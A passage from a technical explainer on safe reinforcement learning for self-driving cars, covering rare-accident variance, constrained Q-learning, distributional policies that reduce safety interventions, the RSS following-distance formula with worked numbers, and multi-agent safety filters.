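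Such a large penalty makes the returns extremely variable. The variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average squared return, so

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr².

If an accident has probability p and carries a penalty of r = 1/p, the variance of the return is about 1/p. For an accident rate of one in a million, the variance is about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000, although returns without an accident differ by at most 2.

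A learner has to estimate the average return from batches of experience. A batch of 10,000 attempts has only a 1 per cent chance of containing an accident. In the other 99 per cent, the policy appears safe. When an accident occurs, it lowers the batch's average by 100 points. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 would take 100 million attempts. Subtracting a baseline, as PPO does, doesn't solve the problem, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate.

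Gigaflow suggests that this is less of a problem in practice than the formula implies. A crash there lowered a driver's reward by only a few points, yet cautious copies of the policy averaged 17.5 years between incidents. One likely reason is that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per drive may have a one-in-fifty chance at the moment a driver pulls out. A critic can learn the risk at that moment, and even a small penalty then outweighs the few seconds saved. Simulators have also become much faster. Episodes in the 2016 work had about 250 steps, so Gigaflow's trillion training steps would equal four billion such episodes, enough for about 4,000 one-in-a-million accidents. But this still doesn't guarantee safety, and more simulation doesn't help with kinds of drivers that the simulator leaves out.

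### Learned preferences and a fixed planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide the policy into a learned part and a conventional planner. The learned part chooses "Desires", which consist of a target speed, a position across the road, and a label for every other vehicle: give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep clear of it. The planner then compares possible trajectories for the next second and picks the one that best fits the Desires among those that satisfy the hard constraints.

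For example, a car that is giving way should reach the crossing point at least 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle. A trajectory that arrives only 0.2 seconds after it gets a penalty of 0.3, which a better speed might outweigh. The hard constraints, which nothing can outweigh, are that the trajectory must stay on the road and must not come close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same time. If the learned part favors pushing into a gap that is too small, the planner has to reject every trajectory that would do so.

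The constraint, like LAV's emergency stop, still depends on a prediction. If another driver leaves the predicted path, the two cars can collide even though the planner followed its rules.

The researchers demonstrated the system on a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and many need to cross to the other side. They first trained it to imitate human drivers, then used self-play, in which one group of cars learned while the other drove with a fixed policy. The groups swapped roles over ten rounds. The demonstration used proprietary software, and the researchers report no collision rates.

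### The lane-change agents' safety module

Huegle and colleagues used a simpler version of this division in their highway agents. The Q-network chose whether to change lanes, and the safety module blocked unsafe changes and kept a safe distance from the car ahead.

The reward has no term for collisions, so the Q-values contain no direct information about crash risk. In the earlier example of a car stuck behind a truck, moving left was worth up to 9.74 and staying behind the truck was worth 7.5. Suppose a fast car is 10 metres behind in the left lane. If the Q-values depend only on the speed each move allows, they don't change, and without the module the agent would probably pull out in front of the fast car.

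More training on the same data would not correct this. The agent that collected the data also had a safety module, so the data contain no lane changes that the module classified as unsafe. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) describes the general problem that a policy without its filter reaches situations missing from the filtered data. Surrogate Q-learning adds other drivers' lane changes, some of which may be dangerous, but it scores them with the same reward, so a driver who cuts in and forces the car behind to brake scores as well as a considerate driver at the same speed.

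### Constrained Q-learning

Checking an action only at the last moment can also lead to poor decisions earlier. An action's Q-value is calculated as if the agent can take the best action in the next state, even if the safety module will forbid it.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample that can be restated as a choice of roads. The north road leads to a fork, where a dangerous route is worth 3 and a safe route is worth 1. The south road leads to a safe route worth 2. If we ignore discounting, ordinary Q-learning values the north road at 3, so the agent takes it. At the fork, the safety check blocks the dangerous route, leaving the agent with 1.

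Constrained Q-learning removes unsafe actions from the calculation of the target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where a′ has to be safe in s′.

The north road is now worth 1, so the agent takes the south road and gets 2. In a larger version with ten distracting branches, constrained Q-learning needed up to 90 per cent fewer samples than Q-learning with an infinite penalty for unsafe states. The inverse Q-learning agent described earlier learned to keep right in the same way.

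The highway test used DeepSet-Q's network and 500,000 steps of random lane changes, with three constraints:

- Safety: a planner that assumes constant speeds has to find the lane change safe.
- Keeping right: the car has to move right if it has a gap of at least 10 seconds both in its own lane and in the lane to the right.
- Comfort: the car may make at most two lane changes in 10 seconds.

To apply the comfort rule, the network learns to predict how many lane changes the agent will make under its current policy over the next five steps, and the agent excludes any action that would take the total above two. A designer can set this limit directly instead of searching for a penalty with the same effect.

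Kalweit and colleagues tested ten training runs in traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles. Constrained Q-learning was the only method that satisfied every constraint at every step, and it also drove close to the desired speed. For comparison, they tried 50 settings of a method that put penalties in the reward and 50 of one that put them in the training loss. These agents either drove fast and broke many rules or obeyed the rules and drove slowly. An agent that applied the constraints only when choosing its actions never changed lanes in any run.

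However, the agents with penalties also used the safety check while driving, so they had no safety violations either. The experiment is good evidence that constrained Q-learning handles the keep-right and comfort rules better, but not that it prevents more crashes.

Another agent was trained on about 20,000 steps from the highD recordings, which included about 5,000 lane changes. It did as well as the agent trained in simulation when tested in simulated traffic of up to 40 vehicles, but their results diverged in denser traffic.

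The same safety check determines which actions the agent may take and which ones count in its Q-learning targets. If the check wrongly assumes that a car in the next lane will hold its speed, the agent may move into that car's path, and it will have learned Q-values based on the move working.

### Learning to need fewer interventions

*Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) uses much more pessimistic assumptions. The simulated car has to cross or merge at junctions where obstacles block its view. The safety check assumes that a hidden car is approaching at top speed from just out of sight, that visible cars on the crossing road will accelerate, and that the car in front will brake to a stop. It also allows for large errors in the measured positions and speeds of visible cars. An action passes only if the simulated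 car could afterwards still stop before the crossing point or clear the junction in time.

A check this strict intervenes often, and each emergency manoeuvre makes the ride less comfortable. The policy is therefore trained to avoid interventions. It earns 1 point for getting across and loses 1 point if it chooses an action that the check rejects, which also ends the training episode.

An ordinary deep Q-network trained with this reward became very slow. Kamran and colleagues instead trained a network to estimate the whole distribution of returns for each action. The car can then rank actions by the average of their worst outcomes, and the parameter α sets what share of the outcomes to include.

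Suppose waiting always returns 0.6, while going returns 0.9 nine times out of ten and −1 the other time, when the safety check has to intervene. Going has the higher average, 0.71. With α = 0.2, the car considers only the worst fifth of the outcomes. For going, half of these are −1 and half are 0.9, which averages −0.05, so the car waits. Changing α makes the car drive more or less cautiously without retraining the network.

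The table gives results without sensor noise and with 30 per cent of the other drivers willing to yield. The intervention cost is the sum of the squared emergency jerks per drive, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.

| Policy | Average crossing time (s) | Intervention cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 7.69 | 83.59 |
| Deep Q-network | 20.00 | 10.79 |
| Distributional, fastest setting | 9.80 | 25.03 |
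| Distributional, most comfortable setting | 11.73 | 10.00 |

The most comfortable setting was almost as fast as the fastest one and had a slightly lower intervention cost than the slow deep Q-network. With heavy sensor noise and the same share of yielding drivers, it still crossed in about half the network's time, but its intervention cost was 25.50, compared with the network's 14.17.

These figures overstate the distributional policy's performance, because the researchers tried ten values of α and reported the best one for each measure. None of the policies had a collision in the 30 test scenarios. That is consistent with the worst-case check working, but 30 scenarios are far too few to measure how often rare accidents happen.

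### What a safe following distance assumes

Worst-case assumptions about other drivers need a limit, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot prevent one of them from steering into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore proposes a more limited goal, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car should never cause an accident, and it should be able to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. RSS defines "reasonable" with explicit numbers.

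For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B).

Here v is the following car's speed and v_f is the speed of the car in front. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond, and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking expected from the car in front. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's.

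Suppose both cars are driving at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres an hour. Take a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and follower braking of 5. If the front car brakes at no more than 7, the safe distance is

12.5 + 0.25 + 67.6 − 44.6 = 35.7 metres.

Suppose the front car brakes at 9 m/s². It stops after 34.7 metres instead of 44.6, so the follower needed a gap of 45.6 metres and its actual gap is almost 10 metres too small. If the follower accelerates while responding and then brakes at 5 m/s², it hits the stationary car at about 36 kilometres an hour, even though it followed the rule exactly, because the assumed value of B was too low. The follower might still avoid the crash by doing better than the rule requires. If it holds its speed while responding and then brakes at 6 m/s², it stops about 6 metres behind the other car.

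A higher value of B would prevent this crash but would also make traffic slower or sparser. The last column shows how many cars per hour one lane could carry at this speed if each car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

| Hardest expected braking (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35.7 | 2,240 |
| 9 | 45.6 | 1,800 |
| No limit | 80.4 | 1,060 |

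Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help choose these values. That would make the assumptions easier to inspect than those of a purely learned policy. The Tartu researchers had to examine collisions to find out how much their policy relied on other road users to cooperate.

They also argue that test driving can't replace explicit rules. A system that averages one fatal accident per million hours has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a million-hour test without one. Simulation would be faster, but a simulator that predicts one policy's accident rate correctly may fail for another. A new policy might do something rare that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not reproduce their reaction.

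The safe distance is also valid only if the car's information is up to date. In the example, another 0.1 seconds of delay adds 3.7 metres to the safe distance. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops safety filters that allow for delayed observations and tests them in CARLA.

### When caution blocks traffic

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because it would block traffic. Even their following-distance formula can be too strict in a traffic jam. With the values from the example, two cars moving at 3 metres per second should be 2.7 metres apart. A car 4.5 metres long would need a gap of almost 10 metres to keep that distance in front and behind when it merges.

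Bouton and colleagues left a gap check out of their dense-traffic experiments because the gaps were too small to pass a strict one, and their learned drivers sometimes collided. A strict check would have prevented some of those collisions, but the car would have had to wait until another driver made room. A policy can learn to encourage other drivers to make room by signaling or edging closer, while the check determines when the gap is large enough.

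A safety filter sometimes intervenes unnecessarily because it fails to find a safe way to continue after the proposed action. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) test each proposed action by sampling many ways of continuing after it. If at least one is safe, the car carries out the action. Otherwise, it follows a safe sequence saved earlier. Sampling several kinds of escape, such as passing an obstacle on either side, makes the filter less likely to miss a safe one.

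At a simulated junction, the unfiltered controller had collisions in 4 out of 100 cases with three vehicles, 12 out of 100 with four and 15 out of 100 with five. The filter prevented all of these collisions, though it sometimes intervened unnecessarily. The safety proof assumes that the controlled actions fully determine what happens next, so it doesn't cover a driver who does something unexpected.

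### Filters for many learned drivers

A policy that performs well on the roads where it trained may still need a filter elsewhere. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) trained groups of cars on maps of a roundabout and a junction in Aachen, Germany. They compared a common penalty for getting too close with a new one based on whether every car could still brake safely to a stop. The table gives collisions per kilometre without a filter, including collisions with lane boundaries.

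| Training penalty | Familiar map | Unfamiliar map |
|---|---|---|
| Getting too close | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| No longer able to stop safely | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The new penalty made the policies much safer on both maps, but they still collided about once every 1.7 kilometres on the unfamiliar one.

The same idea therefore served as a filter during driving. Ten times a second, each car predicts what would happen if it took the proposed action and every car then braked to a stop along its route. If the result is unsafe, the filter makes the smallest change that would make the action safe. If it can't find one, the car brakes. Because the check always preserves the option of braking, the car should never be left without a safe action.

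Many older safety filters check only the next moment. They let a fast car keep its speed while the gap ahead is large, and may require braking only when the gap is already shorter than the stopping distance.

Xu and colleagues deliberately tested their filter on poorly trained policies, with 16 cars on the roundabout and 12 at the junction. It prevented all collisions on familiar and unfamiliar maps. Existing filters either allowed collisions, lost their safety guarantee or braked fully far more often. The researchers then trained the policies further with the filter on and, as in the 2021 study, penalised interventions. In a test based on recorded roundabout traffic, the filtered policies had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14 per cent shorter than that of the 1,264 human drivers.

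The guarantee requires every vehicle to cooperate and to broadcast its position, speed and route without delay. The filter divides the spare space between each pair of cars. If they have 4 metres to spare, it might allow the approaching car to use 3 metres and the other car 1. A human driving the other car wouldn't know about the 1-metre limit and might use 2, leaving a metre less clearance than the filter had calculated. Human drivers also don't broadcast their routes, so on an ordinary road the filter would have to predict where they were going.
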